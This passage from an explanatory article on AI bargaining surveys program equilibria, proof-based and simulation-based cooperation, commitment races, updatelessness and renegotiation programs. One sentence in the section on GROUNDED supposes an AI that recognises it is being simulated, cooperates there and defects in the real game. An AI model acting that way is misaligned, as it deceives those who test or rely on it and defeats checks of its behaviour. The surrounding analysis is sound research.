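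Critch and colleagues call it CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, even though it looks more generous than FAIR. The argument is the same circular one, with cooperation and defection swapped.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be the statement "FAIR with limit k cooperates with its copy". FAIR's code guarantees that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. The bounded theorem then gives a threshold K such that p(k) is true for every k above K. More generally, it applies to any statement p(k) for which S proves

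□₍f(k)₎ p(k) → p(k) for all k,

provided that the limit f(k) grows fast enough. Under reasonable assumptions about the proof system, this means faster than the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because a proof about programs with limit k has to write down the number k, which takes about log k symbols. The limit k itself grows much faster than that, so for large k there is ample room for the proof.

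A small limit on proof length can change the outcome even in an easy case. Critch and colleagues give the example of LENIENT playing against a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, LENIENT can't complete the proof that the other program will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch also extends the result to programs that are not copies. He calls a program fair, roughly, if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, with a limit on proof length that allows for the size of the other program's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough. Unlike COPY, they can therefore cooperate even when their code differs in comments or programming language.

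Critch imagines two copies of FAIR running in separate rooms and printing their answers simultaneously. Neither can gain by defecting at the last moment. What the second program prints can't affect the proof the first has already completed, but a program that printed D would have different code, and the first program would not have found a proof that it cooperates. The argument works only if the code that runs is the code the other side read, which is also what makes any commitment in code credible.

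One weakness of FAIR is that it also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, but it defects against unconditional cooperators, much as Kokotajlo's consequentialists do with anyone who seems likely to give in.

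The larger obstacle is practical, because no computer could search every string of a billion characters for a proof, although a real system could search more cleverly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. In that case, an AI with complete access to another's weights could still fail to find a proof of what the other will do.

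### A machine-checked answer to an open question

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FAIR meets LENIENT with the same limit k. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for one proof system, based on Peano Arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions C and D. In that system, FAIR defects and LENIENT cooperates for every k, so with the payoffs above, FAIR gets 3 and LENIENT gets 0.

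The argument uses symmetry. The proof system treats C and D alike, so swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in FAIR's code produces LENIENT, and vice versa. Swapping them throughout the whole match therefore makes the two programs trade places and flips both actions, so LENIENT must play the opposite of whatever FAIR plays. If FAIR cooperated, LENIENT would defect, but FAIR never cooperates with a defector. FAIR therefore defects and LENIENT cooperates.

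In this match, LENIENT cooperates and FAIR defects. Although each program has the other's complete code, neither can predict the other's move, because neither can find a proof of it within the limit.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code, but this doesn't affect the validity of the proofs. The researchers still have to check that the definitions describe the intended game. They determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search will fail, which is an unsolved problem in logic.

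They also studied which programs would spread in a population if those with higher payoffs became more common. With eight programs and full access to code, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. When programs had only partial information about each other, full cooperation appeared only above a certain level of transparency, and this threshold was higher for programs that required stronger evidence before cooperating. These results come from small sets of hand-picked programs playing one game, so they are weak evidence of what AI developers would choose.

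### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. The difficulty is the endless loop that arises when both programs do this. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids it by having the program occasionally cooperate without running anything:

```
def GROUNDED(other):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return C
    return other(GROUNDED.source)
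```

The function random() returns a number between 0 and 1, so GROUNDED cooperates outright 5% of the time. Otherwise, it runs the other program on GROUNDED's own code and copies the result. If the other program is also GROUNDED, the simulated copy may start another simulation, and so on, but each copy has a 5% chance of ending the chain. A chain contains 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it ran, so two copies of GROUNDED always cooperate.

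Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. GROUNDED does something similar in a one-round game, using simulations in place of earlier rounds.

To see why nobody gains by submitting a different program, let ε be the probability of cooperating outright, and suppose the other program cooperates with probability c. GROUNDED then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. The other program therefore averages

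2[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This rises with c as long as ε is below one half, so the best reply is to cooperate every time and get 2. When ε is 5%, a program that always defects averages only 1.1. GROUNDED averages 0.95 against that program, slightly less than the 1 it would get by defecting, because it sometimes cooperates.

GROUNDED responds only to its opponent's behaviour, so the opponent's comments and programming language don't matter. It can even simulate a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret. But the method works only if the simulated program behaves as the real one will. An AI that could recognise a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the actual game. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general form of this limit: if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only outcomes in which neither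 gains by switching programs are the equilibria of the ordinary game.

### How far simulation reaches

Simulation can also miss cheating that happens at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which one player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to a second player. Sending doubles the money to 6 dollars. The second player can then be fair, returning 4 dollars and keeping 2, or greedy, keeping all 6.

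Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's program once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair. If the second program is greedy with probability q, it averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. Being greedy a quarter of the time earns it 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 dollars it gets by always being fair. It gains because the two runs randomise separately, so it is sometimes fair in the simulation and greedy in the real run. Cooper and colleagues have the first program run two independent simulations and send the money only if both are fair. The second program's average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than 2, so it can no longer gain by being greedy.

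With three or more players, simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more. When the chance of stopping, ε, is 5%, the whole process has at most about a 5% chance of finishing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many levels of simulation each program runs. Each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it has fewer levels left, and all the simulations end together.

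Cooper and colleagues show that shared random numbers also let simulating programs support almost every outcome that any programs could, including some that simulation cannot support without them. In one of their examples, three pirates each get 10 gold pieces if all cooperate, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. If their programs detect defection separately, sometimes only one of them will hire a lawyer, and the defector still gets 14. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot keep all three pirates cooperating without shared random numbers.

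### Every split is an equilibrium, and so is waste

Program games have their own folk theorem, which Tennenholtz proved. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of average payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that some combination of strategies produces it, with each player randomising independently if at all.
- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

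A player's minimax payoff is the lowest that the others can hold it to when it makes its best reply. For player i facing player j, the second condition is

vᵢ ≥ min over sⱼ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, sⱼ),

where vᵢ is player i's average payoff, sⱼ is a strategy for player j, which may be random, and aᵢ is an action for player i.

Copy-matching programs are enough to prove the theorem for two players. Each program plays its part of the agreed outcome if the other program's text matches the agreed text, and otherwise uses the strategy that holds the other player to its minimax payoff. No player gains by submitting a different text, because it would then get at most its minimax payoff. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minimax payoff, because the player could submit a program that makes the best reply.

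In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can guarantee that much by defecting. Mutual cooperation satisfies both conditions, but so do less equal arrangements. For example, there can be a program equilibrium in which one AI always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, so the first averages 1 and the second averages 2.5.

The minimax payoff in the 100-unit game is 0. The worst that one AI can do to the other is to demand 100, and the other can then demand 0 and avoid conflict. Any demands that sum to 100 or less give both AIs at least 0, so all of them can be equilibria. This includes every full split, from 100–0 to 0–100. It also includes very wasteful outcomes, which this program can support:

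```
def TEN(other):
    if other == TEN.source:
        return 10
    return 100
```

If both owners submit TEN, each AI gets 10 and they waste 80 units. An owner who switches to another program faces a demand for 100 and can get at most 0, so neither owner gains by switching. In the ordinary game, either AI would ask for more, but here the threat to demand 100 deters both.

Visible code raises the number of non-random equilibrium outcomes from 101 to 5,151, one for each pair of whole-number demands that sum to 100 or less. About 98% of these outcomes waste some of the resource.

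Conflict is never certain in an equilibrium. If both AIs were certain to get minus 50, either owner could submit a program that always demands 0 and get 0 instead. An equilibrium can still include a small risk of conflict, as the random equilibrium of the 60-or-40 game does.

Later work extended the theorem to programs that can coordinate their random choices. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* does this in a model where payoffs shrink the longer the programs run. In the 60-or-40 game, a shared coin toss could decide which AI gets 60, so that each would average 50 without conflict, but the programs must already agree to use the coin. If the AIs randomise independently, both using the same probabilities, neither can average more than about 41.

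More sophisticated checks don't narrow down the choice of division. Suppose TEN searched for a proof that the other program will demand 10, instead of comparing texts. By Löb's theorem, two such programs would find their proofs and settle on 10–10 as reliably as FAIR settles on cooperation. The same design works for 50–50 or 73–27, depending on the numbers the owners write into it. If both owners write programs that demand 60 on proof that the other will demand 40, and otherwise demand 100, neither proof exists. Both programs then demand 100, so they miscoordinate again and end in conflict, even though each can read all of the other's code.

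In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious aim, and the main difficulty is making it safe. All three designs do this, with different weaknesses. When AIs bargain over 100 units, these programs can make any of the 101 efficient divisions stable, but the owners have to choose a division when they write the programs, before either has seen the other's.

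## One AI commits first and the other reads the commitment

If one AI's program is already fixed and the other AI can read it, they can easily avoid conflict, though perhaps on very unequal terms. Suppose AI 1's owner publishes a program that demands 90 units whatever the other side does. AI 2 uses a program that runs its opponent and takes whatever is left:

```
def REPLY(other):
    return 100 - other(REPLY.source)
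```

REPLY finds that AI 1's program demands 90, so it returns 10. REPLY is easy to exploit because it makes the best possible reply to every fixed demand. An owner who knows that AI 2 runs REPLY can get 90 by demanding 90, and even a demand for 100 would succeed.

AI 2 would do better with a program that couldn't read. If AI 1's owner knows that AI 2 will demand 50 whatever AI 1 does, demanding 90 would lead to conflict, so AI 1 does best to demand 50. AI 2 then gets 50 instead of 10. Reading is a disadvantage here because AI 1's owner expects AI 2 to adapt to what it reads. Kokotajlo's argument for committing early relies on the same expectation.

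Readable code also makes the aggressive commitment more credible. Suppose AI 1 only announces that it will demand 90, and AI 2 thinks there is a probability b that AI 1 is bluffing and will really demand 50. If AI 2 holds out for 50, it averages 50b − 50(1 − b). When b is above 60%, this is more than the 10 it would get by giving in, so AI 2 will hold out. Once AI 2 can read the code and see that nothing in it lowers the demand, b falls to zero and its best reply is to accept 10.

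In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe and colleagues make the general point that the ability to commit is often essential for credible promises, but also for credible threats. They don't discuss readable code, but the same reasoning applies to it. A program that cooperates on proof of cooperation and a program that demands 90 both become more convincing when the other side can check them. Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether commitments that need everyone's consent, such as legal contracts, favour cooperation more than commitments that one party can make alone. AI 1's owner didn't need AI 2's consent to publish a demand for 90. (Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the target's principal doesn't care about, address the damage that threats do.)

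### When simulating another player helps

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. Its main example shows how simulation can help both players. Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of 100,000 dollars. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of 50,000 dollars, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instruct the AI to take all 150,000 dollars. Without simulation, Alice expects this and walks away, so neither gains anything.

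Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test whether the AI will cooperate. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cooperates 93% of the time. Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble. Whether or not she runs the test, she gains $16,250 on average, while Bobble gains $25,000.

If the test were cheaper, Bobble would cheat less often, but Alice would check just as often. At a cost of 1,000 dollars, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time instead of 7%. Alice has to check just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and stealing, and that doesn't depend on what the test costs her. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, except in games with certain ties, cheap simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

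Bargaining has another obstacle, because the players want different divisions. A smaller game shows how the ability to simulate can then hurt the player who has it. The first number in each cell is the simulator's payoff:

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better by choosing left, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. If the simulator is certain to simulate the other player before choosing, the other player can choose right instead. The simulator's best reply is then up, so the other player gets 2 instead of 1 and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2. Even if simulation is free and optional, it adds this equilibrium, which is worse for the simulator, to the original one. If someone pays the simulator to simulate,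 only the worse equilibrium remains.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them protects the money with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the other has no reason to try to steal it. But if the other can easily simulate the choice of password, stealing becomes safe. The password's owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

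In Chicken, paying one player to simulate the other removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator and the one in which both choose at random. In the 60-or-40 game, the simulated AI therefore demands 60 and the simulator takes 40. This avoids conflict, which happens about 3% of the time when both AIs randomise. The simulator still gets 40, the same as its average when both randomise, so the whole benefit goes to the simulated AI. In the full 100-unit game, the simulated AI could take all 100 units.

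These results assume that a player that simulates always makes the best reply to what it finds, as REPLY does. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply, because it rules out a player that reads an aggressive commitment and refuses to give way.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

An AI that always refused demands above 50 would give others no reason to make them, but it would end in conflict with any AI that made one anyway. It can refuse less often and still make such demands unprofitable. Suppose AI 2 regards 50 as fair and accepts a demand for D units with probability a. AI 1 then averages aD − 50(1 − a). For this to be no more than the 50 it could get by making a fair demand,

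a ≤ 100/(D + 50).

At the limit, AI 2 refuses a demand for 60 about 9% of the time and a demand for 80 about 23% of the time. A short program can follow this rule against a fixed demand:

```
def DETER(other):
    demand = other(DETER.source)
    if random() < 100 / (demand + 50):
        return 100 - demand
    return 50
```

When the other program demands 50 or less, the fraction is at least 1, so DETER always takes what is left. When the demand is higher, DETER sometimes demands 50, which causes a conflict.

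| AI 1's demand | AI 2 refuses | AI 1's average | AI 2's average | AI 2's payoff if it always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 9% | 50 | 32 | 40 |
| 80 | 23% | 50 | 4 | 20 |
| 90 | 29% | 50 | −7 | 10 |
| 100 | 33% | 50 | −17 | 0 |

AI 1 averages 50 whatever it demands, so it gains nothing by asking for more. If AI 2 refuses slightly more often, AI 1 loses by asking for more. AI 2 loses nothing by following the rule if it deters every unfair demand. But if AI 1 demands 90 anyway, AI 2 averages minus 7, whereas accepting would give it 10.

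The rule is most useful when two AIs honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose AI 1 thinks it deserves 60 because its owner paid for more of the hardware, while AI 2 thinks 50 is fair. If AI 2 always refused, both would end at minus 50. Under the random rule, they agree about 91% of the time. They still lose 18 units on average, because in the other 9% of cases a combined gain of 100 units becomes a combined loss of 100. If AI 1 sincerely believed it deserved 80, the average loss would be 46 units.

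The idea behind this rule dates from 2013 and came from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky describes it in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two players who know each other's source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. They get 12 each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they defect throughout. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. Yudkowsky's principle allows them to settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each then gets less than the other considers fair for it, so neither profits from its own idea of fairness, but both still do better than if they had always defected.

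Armstrong proposed a simple way to do this, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for it. If AI 1 favours a 60–40 split and AI 2 favours 50–50, AI 1 gets 50 and AI 2 gets 40. They avoid conflict and waste 10 units instead of an average of 18. Neither AI can raise its share by adopting a more selfish idea of fairness, because its share depends only on the other's idea. In Yudkowsky's example, this rule would give the players 11 and 12. Taking one more point from each means that a player who exaggerates loses points instead of just failing to gain any.

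Visible code helps here if both programs are written to adjust, because each can look up what the other counts as fair and lower its demand accordingly. Against a program that demands 60 whatever happens, AI 2 can only accept or refuse, so it must again choose how often to refuse. A comment under *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior* describes random refusal as the typical way to enforce fairness, since it encourages fair offers without ruling out deals between parties whose ideas of fairness differ slightly. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises Yudkowsky's idea mathematically by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not count as exploitation.

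All these rules have to influence the other side before it commits. Once AI 1 has bound itself to demand 90, refusing only reduces AI 2's payoff from 10 to minus 50. AI 2 therefore needs to commit to its refusal rule early enough for AI 1's owner to take it into account, which is another reason to commit first. A comment under Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes this loop in Chicken. Swerving for opponents who always drive straight encourages others to do the same as those opponents. But a player who drives straight against them behaves much as they do, and two such players crash.

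### Choosing a policy before seeing the commitment

One proposed way out of this loop is updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if it could now do better by abandoning it. The usual example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, you receive 1,000 dollars, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 450 dollars on average. Once you see heads, you can only lose money by paying, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

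In the 100-unit game, an updateless AI 2 could read AI 1's demand for 90 and still follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand. If that policy was to hold out for 50, an opponent that foresaw this would have no reason to demand 90. But whether holding out is the best policy depends on which opponents AI 2 expected to meet.

Suppose AI 2 initially thinks it will face an AI that studies its policy and adapts to it with probability r, and otherwise an AI that has already bound itself to demand 90. If AI 2's policy is to take whatever is left, both kinds of opponent demand 90 and it gets 10. If its policy is to hold out for 50, it gets 50 against the adaptable opponent but ends up in conflict with the other and gets −50, for an average of 50r − 50(1 − r). Holding out is better if r is above 60%. If r is 70%, AI 2 will hold out and expect an average of 20.

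AI 1 can reason in the same way. Suppose it initially believes that any opponent would accept an even split and that there is an 80% chance its opponent will give in to a demand for 90. Demanding 90 then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 50 = 62, more than the 50 it could get by asking for half. AI 1 therefore demands 90, AI 2 holds out, and both end up with −50. Each has followed the best policy according to its own starting beliefs. Reading AI 1's code doesn't prevent the conflict, because AI 2 decided in advance to hold out even if it found a demand for 90 there.

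Soto argues that updatelessness moves the problem from the order of commitments to the agents' starting beliefs. Adapting to new information helps an agent avoid some conflicts but lets others influence what it does, while not adapting preserves its bargaining power but leaves it relying on beliefs it formed when it knew less. Soto shares Kokotajlo's worry that merely thinking about an opponent can weaken an agent's position, which is a reason to settle a policy early. Soto sees no rule for deciding which information to act on that works for all starting beliefs. A rule for choosing what to ignore has the same difficulty, because the agent must make that choice either based on the information or without it.

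Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes updatelessness. He argued that a rational agent should never need to avoid learning something, unless another agent accepts a loss in order to punish it for learning. An updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such agents need not avoid information, but said his argument concerns whether an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. In the example, AI 2 loses nothing by reading the demand for 90, but it must still decide in advance whether to take 10 if it finds such a demand.

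Another commenter suggested a compromise, in which agents adapt to what they work out by reasoning but not to what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and races would end in a reasonable way. The commenter accepted that such agents would sometimes lose out. For example, an AI that deduced a rival's commitment by reasoning alone would adapt to it and take what was left. Soto doubted that the line between reasoning and observation is sharp. He also thought that other agents might not follow the same rule, since those that didn't could exploit those that did.

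A third commenter favoured something like DETER, arguing that if talks fail and the opponent has committed to driving straight, an agent should drive straight often enough to make the opponent regret not cooperating. Soto asked why the opponent should accept that agent's idea of fairness, when it might instead commit to punishing any idea of fairness too far from its own. In the 100-unit game, AI 1 could respond to DETER by demanding 90 from any program that contains such a rule. The outcome would again depend on which side expected the other to adapt.

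Soto thinks that whether greater intelligence would solve the problem depends on the kind of task. As an AI gets better at the board game Go, it finds it easier to beat a human but not to beat a copy of itself. Reaching an efficient bargain may be more like playing a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at finding ways to take a little more. He thought it less than 50% likely that superintelligences would easily coordinate on efficient outcomes without falling into commitment races, but he allowed that practical measures designed for the agents that actually exist could greatly reduce the problem. The disagreement is partly about which beliefs AIs will start with, and the exchange contains no evidence about that.

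An agent may also commit badly because it never thought of an important possibility. Under a proposal called *open-minded updatelessness*, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility adds it to its starting beliefs and reconsiders its commitment on that basis. Suppose AI 2 decided to hold out because it had never considered opponents that commit before studying anyone else. After becoming aware of them, it might revise r from 90% to 50%. Holding out would then average 0, so AI 2 would switch to taking whatever is left. It would switch because it would have chosen that policy had it thought of such opponents at the start, not simply to adapt to the particular demand it faces.

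This corrects some early mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that two agents end up with compatible beliefs. Soto describes it as a way to explore which partial commitments are likely to do more good than harm, not as an escape from the trade-off. A defender of the proposal replied that if an agent knows of specific reasons why others might punish it for reconsidering, it can take those reasons into account and stop. Without such reasons, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that reconsidering does harm.

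### Committing without modelling the opponent

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* first proposed a simpler defence, in which an AI commits before simulating the other AI. The post mainly concerns superintelligences so far apart that they can't communicate and can bargain only by simulating each other. If AI 2 commits to demanding 50 before it reads AI 1's program, AI 1 does better to choose a compatible demand than to ask for 90.

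According to the post, superintelligent AIs would have plenty of time to choose well, because neither of the two deadlines they face would force them to rush. An AI must commit before it simulates its opponent and checks what the opponent has committed to, and before its own deliberations become too long for the opponent to simulate.

The argument also has to deal with agents so simple that anyone who thinks about them can tell they will never compromise, such as a program that always returns 90. The post compares them to rocks with ultimatums. Its author argued that real agents of this kind would be either powerless or created by more intelligent agents. In the second case, other AIs would really be bargaining with the creators. A creator can't count on its opponent learning about the simple agent in time, because the opponent may refuse to look until it has committed.

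This requires an AI to think carefully about bargaining without forming too accurate a picture of its opponent. On 13 April 2025, the author added that an AI might form such a picture by accident, before committing to ignore what it had imagined, and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. Avoiding such a picture is especially difficult in the 100-unit game if AI 1's program is only one line long, because anyone who hears what the program does has already simulated it.

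Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI that has bound itself to refuse unfair demands could add an exception for opponents that committed before knowing about the exception, and give in to them. This seems harmless, because the exception can't encourage early commitment by anyone who doesn't know about it. It also avoids conflict with opponents that have already committed. But if AIs generally add it, an agent that binds itself to a high demand before working out how others will respond gets what it demands. AIs then have a reason to commit in ignorance again, so the commitment race returns.

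A commenter had offered a different reason for refusing such demands. An AI that refuses a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to create the rock. Creators might try to hide that decision by making their rocks seem natural. But if most rocks in such negotiations came from unfair creators, other agents would learn to suspect all rocks and refuse their demands. The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but was less certain that they would end fairly at all. A refusal can deter a creator only if the creator can foresee it, which is hard if the refusing agent is much more complex than the creator. However, the author suggested that complex minds may rely on simpler rules that others can predict.

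Readable code could make a refusal easier to foresee. If AI 2's owner publishes DETER before AI 1's owner chooses a program, AI 1's owner can calculate that demanding 90 would yield no more on average than demanding 50. But if AI 1's owner has already published a fixed demand for 90, DETER cannot change it, and the two AIs end up in conflict 29% of the time.

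## The Scheduling Game: programs that clash and then renegotiate

Refusal rules such as DETER are meant to prevent unfair demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that demands will sometimes clash and ask what the programs could do next. The setting is again a program game.

In the paper's main example, the Scheduling Game, two people ask their AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Each AI names one of three slots, and the meeting takes place only if both name the same one. The first person likes Slot 1 best, the second likes Slot 2 best, and both would rather meet in Slot 3 than not at all.

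| | AI 2 names Slot 1 | AI 2 names Slot 2 | AI 2 names Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 names Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **AI 1 names Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **AI 1 names Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Two programs that insist

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider two programs for each side. AI 1's versions are:

```
def INSIST_1(other):
    return SLOT_1

def YIELD_1(other):
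    if other == INSIST_2.source:
        return SLOT_2
    return SLOT_1
```

INSIST always names its owner's favourite slot. YIELD gives way if it finds the exact text of the other side's INSIST, and otherwise names its owner's favourite. AI 2's versions are the same with the slots swapped. YIELD is attractive because it never clashes with INSIST and still gets 3 against a program that always gives way.

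| | AI 2 submits INSIST | AI 2 submits YIELD |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 submits INSIST** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **AI 1 submits YIELD** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose owner 1 thinks the other side will submit YIELD with probability q and INSIST otherwise. Submitting INSIST then earns 3q on average. Submitting YIELD earns 1 − q on average, because two YIELD programs clash. Neither finds an insister, so each names its own favourite slot. A program that always names Slot 2 earns 1 in either case. Only INSIST can earn more, since AI 2's YIELD gives way only to the text of INSIST. INSIST is therefore the best choice when 3q is greater than 1, or q is above one third.

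If both owners put q at 40%, each expects 1.2 from INSIST and 1 from always giving way, so both submit INSIST and they don't meet. Each program receives the other's complete code, but YIELD rewards only a program that visibly ignores what it reads, which gives each owner a reason to submit a program that does so.

This is miscoordination in a program game. The game has a program equilibrium in which AI 1 runs INSIST and AI 2 runs YIELD, and another in which the roles are reversed, but the owners have chosen programs from different equilibria. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a subjective equilibrium, in which each program is the best reply to its owner's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

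### Adding a plan for failed talks

An owner can keep INSIST but add instructions for what to do if it clashes with the other side's program. The result is a renegotiation program, which bargains as before but moves to a better outcome if the first result is wasteful and both programs accept the change. In simplified form:

```
def RENEGOTIATE(other):
    if not is_renegotiator(other):
        return default(other)
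    result = play(default, other.default)
    if improve(result) == other.improve(result):
        result = improve(result)
    return my_part(result)
```

Here default is the program that the owner would otherwise have submitted, such as INSIST. The function improve takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both owners. The program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
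2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It applies both sides' improve functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions return the same improvement, it plays its part in that. Otherwise, it plays its part in the original outcome.

Suppose both owners submit renegotiation programs with INSIST as the default, and both improve functions turn any clash into a meeting in Slot 3. Under the defaults, one AI would name Slot 1 and the other Slot 2, and each owner would get 0. Because both functions replace this clash, both AIs name Slot 3 and each owner gets 1.

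A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would originally have bargained. If both owners convert their programs into renegotiation programs with the same improve function, the change is an SPI, because the new programs either reproduce the original outcome or replace it with one at least as good for both.

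An owner might still worry that other programs will treat a renegotiation program worse than they would treat its default, as YIELD does. If owner 1 puts INSIST inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches the text that AI 2's YIELD checks for, so YIELD names Slot 2, the AIs clash, and owner 1 gets 0 instead of 3. YIELD would have to check the default inside the program to avoid this.

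DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that, if the two programs don't renegotiate, the other program responds to a renegotiation program just as it would to that program's default. They find it implausible that anyone would punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate, since it behaves exactly like its default towards anyone who isn't. Under this assumption, a renegotiation program never does worse than its default. The outcome is the same if the other program doesn't renegotiate or the proposals differ, and at least as good for both if the proposals match.

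### Disagreeing about the improvement

The proposals may well differ, because the owners want different improvements. After the clash, owner 1 might propose Slot 1 and owner 2 might propose Slot 2. Either proposal would give both owners more than 0, but because the proposals don't match, both still get 0. This return of the original bargaining problem is known as the SPI selection problem.

Programs can avoid some of these failures by accepting a set of outcomes instead of proposing one. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Owner 1 can accept Slot 1 and every outcome worse than Slot 1 for both owners. Owner 1 then still has a chance of getting 3, but can get a smaller improvement if the other program won't accept Slot 1.

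The owners must use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no particular reason to prefer one rule to another, so choosing a rule is like agreeing on a programming language. If a rule tends to favour owner 1, owner 2 can submit a smaller set, which leaves fewer outcomes for the rule to select from. Any outcome that is possible under one rule is also possible under another, because both owners can submit sets that contain only that outcome. The argument assumes that owners expect the same results under every rule, which the paper presents as reasonable but does not prove.

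### Sets that depend on the other side's set

A fixed set can cost an owner a better deal. The paper shows this with diagrams, but an example with invented numbers makes the same point. Suppose the programs can use shared lotteries, and after a clash AI 1's program accepts either of these:

- a half chance of meeting in Slot 1, worth 1.5 to owner 1 and 0.5 to owner 2
- a half chance of meeting in Slot 3, worth 0.5 to each

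Owner 1 is considering whether to also accept a guaranteed meeting in Slot 3, which is worth 1 to each owner. If AI 2's program accepts only the half chance of Slot 3 and the guaranteed meeting, this addition raises both payoffs from 0.5 to 1. But if AI 2's program accepts only the half chance of Slot 1 and the guaranteed meeting, owner 1 would get 1.5 without the addition and might get only 1 with it, because the selection rule might choose the guaranteed meeting.

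The solution is to let the set depend on what the other program accepts. Owner 1's program can then offer the certain meeting only when this would not replace something better for owner 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation. In simplified form:

```
def CONDITIONAL(other):
    if not uses_sets(other):
        return default(other)
    result = play(default, other.default)
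    mine = accept(other.accept, result)
    theirs = other.accept(accept, result)
    overlap = mine & theirs
    if overlap:
        result = select(overlap)
    return my_part(result)
```

Each accept function reads the other side's accept function and the result of the defaults, then returns a set of acceptable improvements. The symbol & means the overlap of the two sets. If the sets don't overlap, both programs play their parts in the original result.

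### What each owner can safely add

The guarantee relies on the Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, which gives each player the worst payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, player i's PMM payoff is

mᵢ = min over a in E of uᵢ(a).

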